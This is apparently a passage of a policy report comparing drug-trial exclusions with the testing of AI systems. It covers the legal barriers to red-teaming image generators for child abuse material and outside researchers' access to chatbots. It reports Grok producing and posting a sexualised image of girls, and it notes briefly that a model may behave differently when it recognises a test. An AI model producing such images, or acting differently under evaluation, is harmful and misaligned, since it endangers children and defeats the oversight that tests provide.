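These events affected a third of new drugs, but most led doctors to use a drug more carefully, and only three drugs left the market. One was the psoriasis treatment Raptiva. Its maker withdrew it in 2009 after three confirmed cases of a usually fatal brain infection, all in patients who had taken it for more than three years. Its main trials had lasted months, so the harm could easily have gone unnoticed even with many more volunteers.

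NEJM Clinician summarises a study that found similar results for an earlier group of 548 drugs, approved between 1975 and 1999. Of these, 45 acquired boxed warnings and 16 were withdrawn. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of launch. A review of drugs for acute injuries, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years.

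*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. This rate looks much worse than Downing and colleagues' because it includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label, which they left out. Only six of the 52 drugs gained a boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two left the market for safety reasons. Under Downing and colleagues' narrower definition, at most 12 drugs, or 23%, had an event, though these drugs were probably followed for less time.

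Companies do not always have to run new trials after approval. Of the 110 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 had at least one requirement for further study of some kind, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of the 110 had no requirement or commitment for a new clinical study. Regulators learn about the rare risks of such drugs largely from doctors' reports, insurance records and voluntary trials run for other reasons.

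### Women of childbearing potential

In the United States, doctors may prescribe an approved drug to almost anyone, including patients unlike those in its trials. So if a rule keeps a group out of trials, people in that group will probably still take the drug, but nobody will have measured its effects on them.

In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep women of childbearing potential out of phase 1 and early phase 2 trials, except for life-threatening diseases. It wanted to prevent birth defects like those thalidomide had caused. The FDA's definition of these women covered nearly everyone who had not reached menopause, including women who used contraception, were single or had husbands with vasectomies. They could join later trials once there was some evidence of the drug's benefit and companies had finished animal studies of reproduction. But companies choose the dose in the early trials,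 so they often chose it from data on men.

The FDA reversed this advice in 1993. It reasoned that pregnancy tests and contraception could protect a fetus during a short trial, and it told companies to look for differences between the sexes. It can now put a trial of a drug for a life-threatening disease on hold if the company excludes men or women only because they can have children.

The FDA approved the sleeping pill zolpidem, sold as Ambien, in December 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. In 2013 it halved the dose for women, because eight hours after taking a 10-milligram tablet, about 15% of women and 3% of men still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair their driving. Twenty years of use had not led to a correction, although blood tests on a few hundred volunteers were enough to show the problem.

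Campaigners often rely on broader evidence from GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001), in which Congress's audit office reviewed ten prescription drugs withdrawn since January 1997. A congressional summary, *Most Drugs Withdrawn in Recent Years Had Greater Risk for Women*, reports that eight of the ten posed greater risks to women than to men. Four of the eight may have harmed more women because doctors prescribed them more often to women. The other four had more adverse events in women even though both sexes used them widely.

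The review doesn't show that exclusion caused the harm. One of the eight, the bowel drug Lotronex, had been tested mainly on women and was sold only for women. Three others, the allergy drugs Seldane and Hismanal and the heartburn drug Propulsid, could disturb the heart's rhythm, a reaction that is more common in women. It was rare enough that a trial with equal numbers of men and women could easily have missed it, although careful heart tracings from women in early trials might have revealed a warning sign. KFF Health News' *GAO Report Says Banned Drugs Harm Women More than Men* notes that many of the drugs went on sale before the FDA required companies to examine risks to women. The zolpidem case is stronger evidence because a particular mistake can be traced to a measurable difference between the sexes.

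Women's participation in drug trials improved after 1993, though less so in early-stage trials. According to GAO's 2001 report *Women's Health*, women made up 52% of participants in the trials supporting then-recent drug applications, but only 22% in the small initial safety studies.

### Pregnant women

Pregnant women are still largely absent from trials. According to an analysis of an international trial register, cited by the law firm Mills & Reeve, only 4% of trials over a decade included them. Pregnant women still take many medicines. Some have epilepsy, asthma or HIV and cannot safely stop treatment, and others take a drug before they know they are pregnant.

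Adam, Polifka and Friedman (2011), in *Evolving Knowledge of the Teratogenicity of Medications in Human Pregnancy*, examined how much doctors knew about the risk of birth defects, using ratings from a panel of experts who review the published evidence on each drug. Of the 172 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010, 168 (98%) had an undetermined risk in human pregnancy, and 126 (73%) had no human data. Only about 5% of drugs from the two preceding decades had moved by a full risk category in the previous ten years. Drugs that began with an undetermined rating took an average of 27 years to get a more precise one. Many of these drugs may be harmless in pregnancy, but a woman deciding whether to take one cannot know whether it is.

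Without trial data on pregnant women, doctors and patients can end up using a harmful drug or avoiding a helpful one. *E21 Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials*, a draft guideline published by the FDA, lists both dangers, along with wrong doses, since pregnancy changes how the body absorbs and clears medicines. Covid-19 vaccines are a recent example of avoidance. The first large trials excluded pregnant women, and British authorities initially advised most of them not to have the vaccine. They changed the advice in April 2021, after American records of vaccinated pregnant women raised no concern. That October, NHS England reported that one in five Covid patients who had needed a lung-bypass machine since July was an unvaccinated pregnant woman. The lack of trial data left doctors with little evidence to reassure these women, though it was not the only reason they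 were unvaccinated.

The E21 draft comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The draft asks companies to consider including pregnant women in trials of any product that women of childbearing potential are likely to use, and to plan for this from early in development. The decision would depend on animal results, what is known about similar drugs, the stage of pregnancy and the chance that the woman herself would benefit. It also asks companies to reconsider routinely removing women who become pregnant during a trial, because they have already been exposed to the drug and their pregnancies could provide evidence.

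The draft dates from May 2025 and is not yet in force. Regulators took comments until that September, and *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*, a trade press report, says the final version is not expected until early 2028. The guideline that ICH members adopted in final form at their June 2026 assembly was an annex on trial conduct, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* described E21 as still with its working group, which reported good progress. Even after E21 is adopted, each regulator will have to put it into effect, and companies will then need years to complete trials under it.

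### Children

Doctors long treated children with drugs that companies had tested only on adults, and guessed the dose from body weight. This can be dangerous because children's organs process drugs differently. Kelsey recalled that the antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, whose livers could not break it down as an adult's could.

From 1997, under a law passed by Congress, companies could earn six more months of protection from generic competition by carrying out paediatric studies at the FDA's request. A 2003 law then let the FDA require such studies for many new drugs. In *Improving Pediatric Dosing Through Pediatric Initiatives*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2008) reviewed the first 108 drugs whose labels changed after studies that the FDA had requested.

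| Change to the label | Number of drugs |
|---|---|
| Use extended to new age groups | 77 |
| New safety information | 34 |
| New or revised dosing, or data on how children's bodies process the drug | 23 |
| Information that the drug had not been shown to work in children | 19 |
| New formulation for children | 12 |

Gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, was one of the drugs whose labels got a new dose. Children of three and four clear it so quickly that they need more per kilogram than older children do, so a doctor who scaled down the adult dose by weight would have given them too little. In a trial of the anaesthetic propofol as a sedative for children in intensive care, 9% of those given propofol died, compared with 4% of those given other sedatives. The trial did not prove that propofol caused the extra deaths, but hospitals had been using it this way without any comparison with other sedatives.

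The 19 drugs without evidence of benefit are perhaps the best argument for paediatric trials. Children who took them faced the side effects of treatments that might not help them. The 108 drugs are not a random sample, because companies had most to gain by studying their best-selling products. The results therefore can't show how often adult doses are wrong for children across all medicines.

### The case for leaving people out

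Fetuses and young children cannot consent to a trial, and an injury at that age may last a lifetime. Healthy volunteers in phase 1 trials take on risk without any medical benefit, as does a pregnant woman who takes a test drug for a condition she doesn't have. Some harms also appear so late that a trial would expose people to them without detecting them in time. Starting in the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in daughters exposed in the womb, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties.

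DES is also evidence on the other side. *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol During Pregnancy Have Therapeutic Value?* (Dieckmann et al., 1953) reports a trial that gave DES to 840 pregnant women and a placebo to 806, and found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. The trial exposed several hundred children to a harmful drug, and some of the mothers later said that nobody had told them what they were taking. But if doctors had acted on the result, they would have spared the much larger number of children who were exposed over the next 18 years.

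Healthy adults can suffer severe injuries in trials too. In March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six young men took the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Two others received a placebo. The dose was 1/500th of one that had been safe in monkeys. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006), written by doctors who treated the men, reports that all six had a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill with failing lungs and kidneys within a day. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

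British regulators and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The animal tests misled them because important immune cells in the monkeys lacked the protein that the antibody acts on in people. The investigators had also started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, so all six men had the drug in their bodies before the first showed symptoms. Kelsey described a similar error in a South Dakota trial of morphine-like painkillers in the early 1950s. Staff were still giving injections when the first volunteer lost consciousness, and they could not revive two of the volunteers.

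After the TGN1412 trial, an expert group appointed by the British government recommended that trials of new drugs of this kind begin with one person, wait before giving the drug to anyone else, and base the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to affect human cells. The European Medicines Agency included similar advice in its 2007 guideline on first human trials. A Russian company later resumed trials of the antibody at a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers did not have the same reaction. Regulators thus dealt with the danger by changing the dose and the order of injections. A ban on first human trials would also have prevented the injuries, but it would have stopped every new drug.

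Disasters in early trials are rare. Emanuel and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Risks of Non-oncology Phase I Research in Healthy Volunteers*, reviewed 394 trials at three centres run by Pfizer and found no deaths among 11,028 participants who took a study drug. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the risk of death is about one in 3,700 participants. Other drug companies may be less careful, and a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016.

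Nearly all the children harmed by thalidomide were born to women who had been prescribed or sold it in the ordinary way, though the drug is the usual argument for keeping pregnant women out of trials. Merrell's careless distribution in America was probably no safer for each woman who took the tablets, but it did less damage than the sales in Europe because it reached far fewer pregnant women. This favours small trials with good records over general use. It also supports completing animal studies first and leaving pregnant women out of trials of drugs that offer them little benefit. Testing a new sleeping pill in early pregnancy would be hard to justify, but there is a stronger case for testing a new HIV treatment because the infection endangers both mother and child.

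### How far registries can replace trials

When a trial would be unethical or too small, researchers can follow patients who are already taking the drug. A pregnancy registry, for example, enrols women who have used a particular medicine and records their babies' health. It needs to enrol many women because about 3% of babies have a major birth defect even without exposure to the drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%, researchers would need about 1,500 pregnancies in each group. Few companies would run a trial of that size in early pregnancy, and few women would join it.

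The HIV drug dolutegravir, which the FDA approved in 2013, shows how useful such records are and how easily small numbers mislead. *Neural-Tube Defects with Dolutegravir Treatment from the Time of Conception* (Zash et al., 2018) reported on a project that recorded births at hospitals in Botswana. Among 426 babies whose mothers were taking the drug when they conceived, four had a serious defect of the brain or spine, a rate of 0.94% compared with about 0.12% for other HIV treatments. Regulators warned women who might become pregnant, and some countries held back the drug even though it worked better than the alternatives. As the project recorded thousands more births, the rate fell to about 0.1%, the same as for other treatments, but this was not clear until 2022, nine years after approval.

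In *Efficacy and Safety of Dolutegravir with Emtricitabine and Tenofovir Alafenamide Fumarate or Tenofovir Disoproxil Fumarate*, Lockman and colleagues (2021) report a trial that randomly assigned 643 pregnant women with HIV to different treatments. At delivery, 98% of those taking dolutegravir had the virus under control, compared with 91% of those taking the older standard drug. The records from Botswana could not have shown this difference as clearly, because women on different drugs may also differ in their health and care. But treatment in the trial started after the first trimester, so the trial could not measure defects that arise in the first weeks of pregnancy. Registries are therefore best for measuring rare harms and the effects of early exposure, while trials are better for finding the right dose and comparing treatments. Under E21, companies should likewise keep collecting data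 after approval, especially on rare or delayed outcomes.

A registry can also help control a known danger. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that doctors and patients registered and that women used contraception and took regular pregnancy tests. Boston University's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* enrolled 26,655 patients in a mandatory survey. None reported a pregnancy, but only 6%, about 1,600, were women who could have become pregnant. If they answered honestly, the upper bound is about one pregnancy in 530 such women. The survey is good evidence that strict conditions on use can keep a dangerous drug away from the people it would harm.

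### Where software differs

Test results can go out of date much sooner for AI systems than for drugs. A drug stays chemically the same after approval, so a ten-year-old trial still describes the tablet on sale today, but developers change software every few weeks, and an old test may describe a version that nobody uses any more. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, so its trials can test the drug for those conditions. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses, so all of its use resembles prescribing a drug outside its approved conditions. Finally, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a molecule acts the same way inside and outside a trial.

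In other ways, software is much easier to test. A developer can run a model through a million simulated conversations without risk to a patient, repeat a failure exactly and try a correction the same afternoon. As the TGN1412 trial showed, drug companies have no simulated human body good enough to replace volunteers, so they must put some people at risk to learn how a drug will affect others. The ethical case for restricting ordinary laboratory tests of software is therefore weaker than the case for restricting drug trials.

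The comparison is closer for field trials, but consent works differently. A trial drug rarely endangers anyone except the volunteers who agreed to take it and, if a volunteer is pregnant, the fetus. Investigators can limit the danger by starting with one person and a tiny dose. A self-driving car or an AI agent can injure someone who has never heard of the trial, as Uber's car did in Tempe. A developer can also start small, by restricting where a car drives or what an agent may do, but it usually cannot ask everyone who might be hurt for permission.

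## Laws that made it a crime to test image generators for child abuse imagery

In Britain and the United States, it is generally a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, including realistic images made with AI. A developer therefore cannot fully test whether its image generator will produce such material without risking prosecution. The developer may still release the generator to the public, because the law bans the images but not general-purpose tools that someone could misuse to make them.

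Legislators did not plan this combination, since Parliament passed the main British offences in 1978 and 1988, long before image generators existed. It allowed few exceptions because hardly anyone has a good reason to make or keep such images. The 1978 Act has a defence for someone who needs to make an image to prevent or investigate crime, but a developer who relied on it would have to prove that need in court. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote to another peer that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this material (Hanson, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2025). The second half of that phrase suggests even the government was unsure how far the ban reached.

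Releasing an untested model may also be legally risky. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, argues that a provider can be criminally liable for illegal images that users make with its model, even if the provider's terms forbid such images and it offers the model only outside Germany. It recommends testing as one way to reduce that liability.

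*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, sets out what American law allows different organisations to do.

| | Hold the material | Generate it to assess a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes |

Police can lawfully run the test, but Kale and colleagues note that police may lack the money or technical skill to do so. The developers have the skill and could correct a fault the same day, but the law does not allow them to look for it directly.

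### The British testing defence

On 12 November 2025, ministers tabled amendments to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill to replace its power to authorise tests for child abuse material with a broader one. The new power also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

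Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The testing must aim to find out whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. The Act does not limit who may apply for authorisation. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government said it had in mind as testers AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and has them removed.

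The defence can cover making, possessing and distributing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography or a manual on child abuse, and creating intimate images of adults without consent. It extends to equivalent offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. It does not cover some of the Act's other new pornography offences, though ministers can add offences by regulations.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. An authorised tester would need a legal defence to keep and study one of these adapted models.

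Ministers have not yet set most of the conditions for testing. The Act allows them to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the rules. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records Hanson telling the House of Lords that both Houses would have to approve the regulations and that testers would face "strict mandatory operational safeguards". The government also promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. Section 111 does not require companies to tell anyone what their tests find, but ministers could make that a condition.

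The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026. The defence will not exist until ministers use that power, and by early December they do not appear to have published any regulations or authorised any tester. A British developer who ran the test today would therefore face much the same legal risk as in 2025. The new offence for image generators was still not in force in August 2026.

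Ministers justified the change by arguing that, without tests, the authorities can only remove images after someone has made and shared them. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that testing would allow developers to make AI systems "safe at the source". This argument is sound for a model that one company hosts and can correct, but it applies less well to a model that people have downloaded, because they can remove its safeguards. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from openly available models. Tests before release could still help a developer decide whether to publish such a model.

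### Whether testing should be compulsory

The Act permits testing but does not require it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the amendment but told the BBC that "this cannot be optional" and that developers should have a legal duty to use it (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, 2025). A voluntary defence helps companies that already want to test, but it does not make a company test if it would rather not know the result or expects to lose users by tightening its safeguards.

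The government has resisted compulsory tests of advanced AI more generally. In December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he warned Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it made rules alone. This worry applies less to abuse images, which are illegal in most countries, so every large developer already has a reason to prevent them.

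If Britain imposed a duty to test, however, an American company that ran the test in California could break federal law, because the new defence covers only offences under British law. To avoid this, the company would have to do the work in Britain or give an authorised British organisation access to the model. Parliament would also have to wait for the defence to take effect before imposing the duty, because the required testing would still be a crime in Britain until then.

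The Act also lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026), a law firm's summary. Ministers might be able to use that power to require testing without another Act. Kale and colleagues suggest a milder requirement, that developers assess the risks to children before they deploy a system. A company could do this without generating any illegal material, but it would then have to rely on indirect evidence about the most important risk.

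### What the Internet Watch Foundation's figures count

The government announced its amendment alongside new figures from the IWF. The IWF acted on 199 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material between January and October 2024, and on 426 in the same months of 2025.

Each report is a webpage, which may contain one image or hundreds. The number of AI images and videos on those pages fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, while the number in the most severe legal category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. Reports therefore more than doubled, while images and videos fell by 14% overall and rose by 18% in the most severe category. Later figures point more clearly to growth. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI images and videos as realistic abuse material in 2025, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), and found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than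 in all of 2025, according to *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). The government's factsheet gives an increase of 26,385% in AI videos between 2024 and 2025, but the 2024 total was only 13.

These figures don't measure the effect of the testing ban, because the same restrictions applied throughout and there is no period of lawful testing for comparison. Image generators also became better and more popular, and the counts depend partly on where the IWF's analysts look. Many of the images came from models that offenders had adapted for the purpose, and testing by the original developers might not have prevented those images.

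To estimate the effect, researchers would need to know which model produced each image, then compare models that developers had tested directly with similar models that they had not. Labels embedded in AI images could help trace them, but offenders try to remove the labels. For now, the IWF's figures are good evidence that the harm is serious, but they are of little use for estimating how much of it testing would prevent.

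### The American debate over a safe harbour

American law is less clear about which images are illegal. The First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenage girls (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*). This protection does not help testers much, because they cannot be sure in advance which kind of image a model will produce.

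Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, then studied how the legal risk affects companies. For a 2025 report, introduced in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, she and her colleagues interviewed 52 people, including police, teachers, legislators, victims and staff of technology platforms. They found that legal risk was hindering red-teaming for this material at mainstream AI companies. The interviews are good evidence that company staff feel constrained, but they cannot show how many faults the companies missed as a result.

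In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Pfefferkorn said that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said the nonprofit would do more of this research itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn instead relies on partners who can legally store and review the material, and its engineers have to wait for the partners' answers.

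Pfefferkorn prefers a safe harbour, a narrow federal law that would protect companies from prosecution for testing their models responsibly. The alternatives she describes are quicker but weaker. The Justice Department could publish a letter saying that it will not bring such cases, much as it adopted a policy in 2022 against charging computer security researchers who look for weaknesses in good faith. A president could also issue an executive order. A later administration could cancel either at any time, and images made under the old policy would still exist. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but it could hardly do that for every developer.

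State laws alone cannot solve the problem. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child abuse imagery, but a tester there could still face federal charges. A promise from an AI company would not be enough either. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies offer safe harbours to outside researchers, but these cover civil liability, and no company can waive a criminal law.

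Congress does not appear to have passed a federal safe harbour since. In July 2026 Kale and colleagues still described intentionally generating the material as illegal in the United States, and asked policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to assess models. Legal protection for testers faces some political opposition. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Washington see it as a favour to large technology companies, which they would rather punish.

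### The dispute over Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, responded to a user's request on 28 December 2025 by producing and posting an image of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* reports that Grok's account then posted an apology and said xAI was reviewing the failure. A user had also prompted the apology, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew or intended. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

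In the New York Times, Pfefferkorn used the case to argue for a safe harbour. In her view, xAI and its competitors should test their models rigorously for this fault, but companies are afraid to do so because the law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. According to Newser's summary of the essay, she also wanted Congress to hold immediate hearings. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agreed about the law but doubted that xAI was much interested in a safer model, since it promotes Grok as "unfiltered".

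The legal risk probably explains only part of what went wrong. Grok's users were also making sexualised images of adults, and xAI could have tested for that with photographs of consenting adults without risking a breach of child abuse laws. If Grok had failed such a test, the company would have had good reason to suspect that children were in danger too. Once users had posted the images publicly, xAI could see without further testing that its safeguards were failing. The case is a stronger argument for a duty to test and correct faults than for a safe harbour alone.

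### Indirect checks and their limits

Companies still run child safety tests. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, agreed in 2024 to follow principles from Thorn that include red-teaming for AI-generated abuse material. Anthropic told Mithani that its experts do such work. Few companies describe their testing publicly. The Tech Coalition's industry guide, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, advises companies to imitate real misuse as closely as the law allows. According to Kale and colleagues, developers say they either test harmless substitutes or avoid this kind of test.

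Developers can check a model indirectly by searching its training data. Hotlines supply digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which a developer can compare with its own files without looking at the originals. This finds copies of known images but can miss new ones. Even if the search finds nothing, the model may still be able to produce illegal images, because generators can combine things they learned separately.

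Thorn therefore suggests that developers assume, as a precaution, that a model can produce abuse material if it can depict children and, in separate images, adult nudity. The check is simple and creates nothing illegal, but a generator with excellent safeguards could get the same result as one with none.

Researchers have used innocent substitutes to study this ability to combine ideas. Kale and colleagues trained a model on pictures of blond people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture that showed both, and it could still generate blond people in glasses. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University and her colleagues removed about 94% of the images of children from a model's training data, and the model could still depict a child wearing glasses. These experiments are good evidence that developers cannot rely on partial filtering. They do not measure how often a particular commercial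 product would produce illegal images, because its safeguards do not try to block glasses.

Developers can also examine the filters that are supposed to reject illegal requests. Kale and colleagues warn that the requests testers invent may not resemble what offenders write, and that there is no public benchmark for comparing different companies' filters. Even if a system passes thousands of tests with a harmless substitute, the results show how it handles illegal requests only if it treats both the same way, and checking that would require the forbidden test.

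### More images, distressed testers and false testers

Direct tests would create some illegal images, which can do harm even if they don't show a real event. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that synthetic images can normalise the abuse of children and draw new people into offending. They warn against treating such images as a harmless outlet. The British government says that offenders also use them to groom and blackmail children, and that many depict real victims.

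Most of these harms depend on someone keeping, sharing or using the images. A tester who deletes an image at once would cause far less harm, although a model might still reproduce a real child's face, and a leak would be serious. The number of images can also be small. A model with good safeguards might withstand thousands of attempts without producing any illegal image. Testers who only want to know whether a safeguard can fail may stop after one such image, but estimating the failure rate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 failures. A regulator could allow the first kind of test widely and require special permission for the second. Kale and colleagues also want research on audits that stop before a model has completed an image, which might eventually remove much of this problem.

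Testing may also harm the testers, because exposure to abuse material can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Kale and colleagues' summary, *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, says that the harm to police and content moderators is well documented, while the effect on red-teamers remains an open question. Software can blur or sort images before a person looks at them, but people still have to find the failures that automated tests miss. Pixel Envy notes that AI companies often outsource red-teaming to contractors in developing countries. If Britain's wellbeing rules protected only a company's own employees, they could leave out many of the people most exposed.

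A defence could also attract offenders who pretend to be safety researchers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. The British system is stricter, because the government must approve testers before they start and can withdraw its approval. This prevents anyone from inventing a research purpose after an arrest, but it also excludes independent researchers whom ministers have not approved. Pfefferkorn's version would let each company control who examines its model. Britain could avoid that by authorising the IWF or another outside body, if developers give it access.

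## Outside researchers' access to released AI models

Developers can freely test their own models for most faults, other than the ability to produce abuse imagery, so the restrictions fall mainly on outsiders. Anyone can open an account with a chatbot that millions of people use and rely on it for homework, legal questions or medical advice. But the company decides who may test the chatbot. A researcher who uses the same kind of account to measure how often it gives dangerous answers may be breaking the company's rules, and the company can close the account.

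### Contracts, suspended accounts and computer-misuse law

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its model, and its terms of service make that list part of a contract. To prevent misuse, companies forbid users from generating hate speech, misinformation or abusive images. A tester usually has to generate such output to find out whether the model will produce it, and so breaks the same clause as a malicious user.

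A company could sue a researcher for breach of contract, but suspending the researcher's account is much cheaper. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or refunds, costing him hundreds of dollars. Researchers often need the same account for other projects, so the threat of losing it can deter them even if they doubt that anyone would sue.

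A tester may also face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 American law against using a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. A company could argue that its terms define what it has authorised. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people who are entitled to open a file do not break this law by using it for an improper purpose. But the Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers does not stop a company from suing them. OpenAI has already accused The New York Times of hacking, in a request that a court dismiss parts of the newspaper's copyright suit, which used outputs the newspaper had obtained from OpenAI's models.

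### The copyright law on technical locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is copyrighted, so researchers feared that getting past an AI model's safeguards might violate the law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption protected good-faith research into security flaws but did not clearly cover tests for bias or harmful content. A 2023 petition asked for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and supporters later widened the request to include other research on whether the models are trustworthy.

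In October 2024 the Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The Office accepted the research was important, but concluded that most of the obstacles came from the companies' control over their platforms. An exemption from section 1201 would not restore a suspended account or cancel a contract term. The Office also thought much ordinary red-teaming falls outside section 1201. On its reading, a researcher who prompts a model through its normal interface is not bypassing an access control, even if the prompts are meant to make the model break its rules.

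For most testers, the reasoning was therefore more useful than an exemption would have been, because it suggested that they had not needed one. It is not a court ruling, though, and a judge could disagree. It also does not apply to someone who breaks into a company's servers to examine a model directly. Researchers who want an exemption for less straightforward cases can try again in the next round, with rules due in October 2027.

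### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies, the four that had suspended researchers plus Google, Meta and Cohere. Some offered legal protection to people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account, but this protection seldom covered research on harmful or biased answers. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

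Companies also ran access programmes for selected researchers, but applicants without contacts inside a company might never get a reply. Much of the testing was done on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could download it and run it on their own computers without risking suspension for breaking the usage policy. The restrictions may therefore have led researchers to focus on the models that were easiest to test.

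The evidence for these effects came from informal discussions among people who went ahead with their research. As the paper acknowledges, this leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely. The discussions show that the problem existed, but not how many studies were lost.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers, would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law and would waive any conflicting terms of service. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, with independent review of applications for access, a transparent way to appeal suspensions and reinstatement for those the company had penalised by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually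 90 days, and stop if they came across other people's private data.

The company could not be the only one to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. To keep the company from favouring friendly researchers, universities or nonprofits could decide who gets access. The University of Michigan already did this for some of Meta's social media data.

Before the paper was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained ambiguous. The larger changes came in the autumn of 2026 and benefited a few chosen organisations.

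### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators of the company's safety practices "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would also expand outside evaluators' access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, had begun to receive the promised access. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reported that six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

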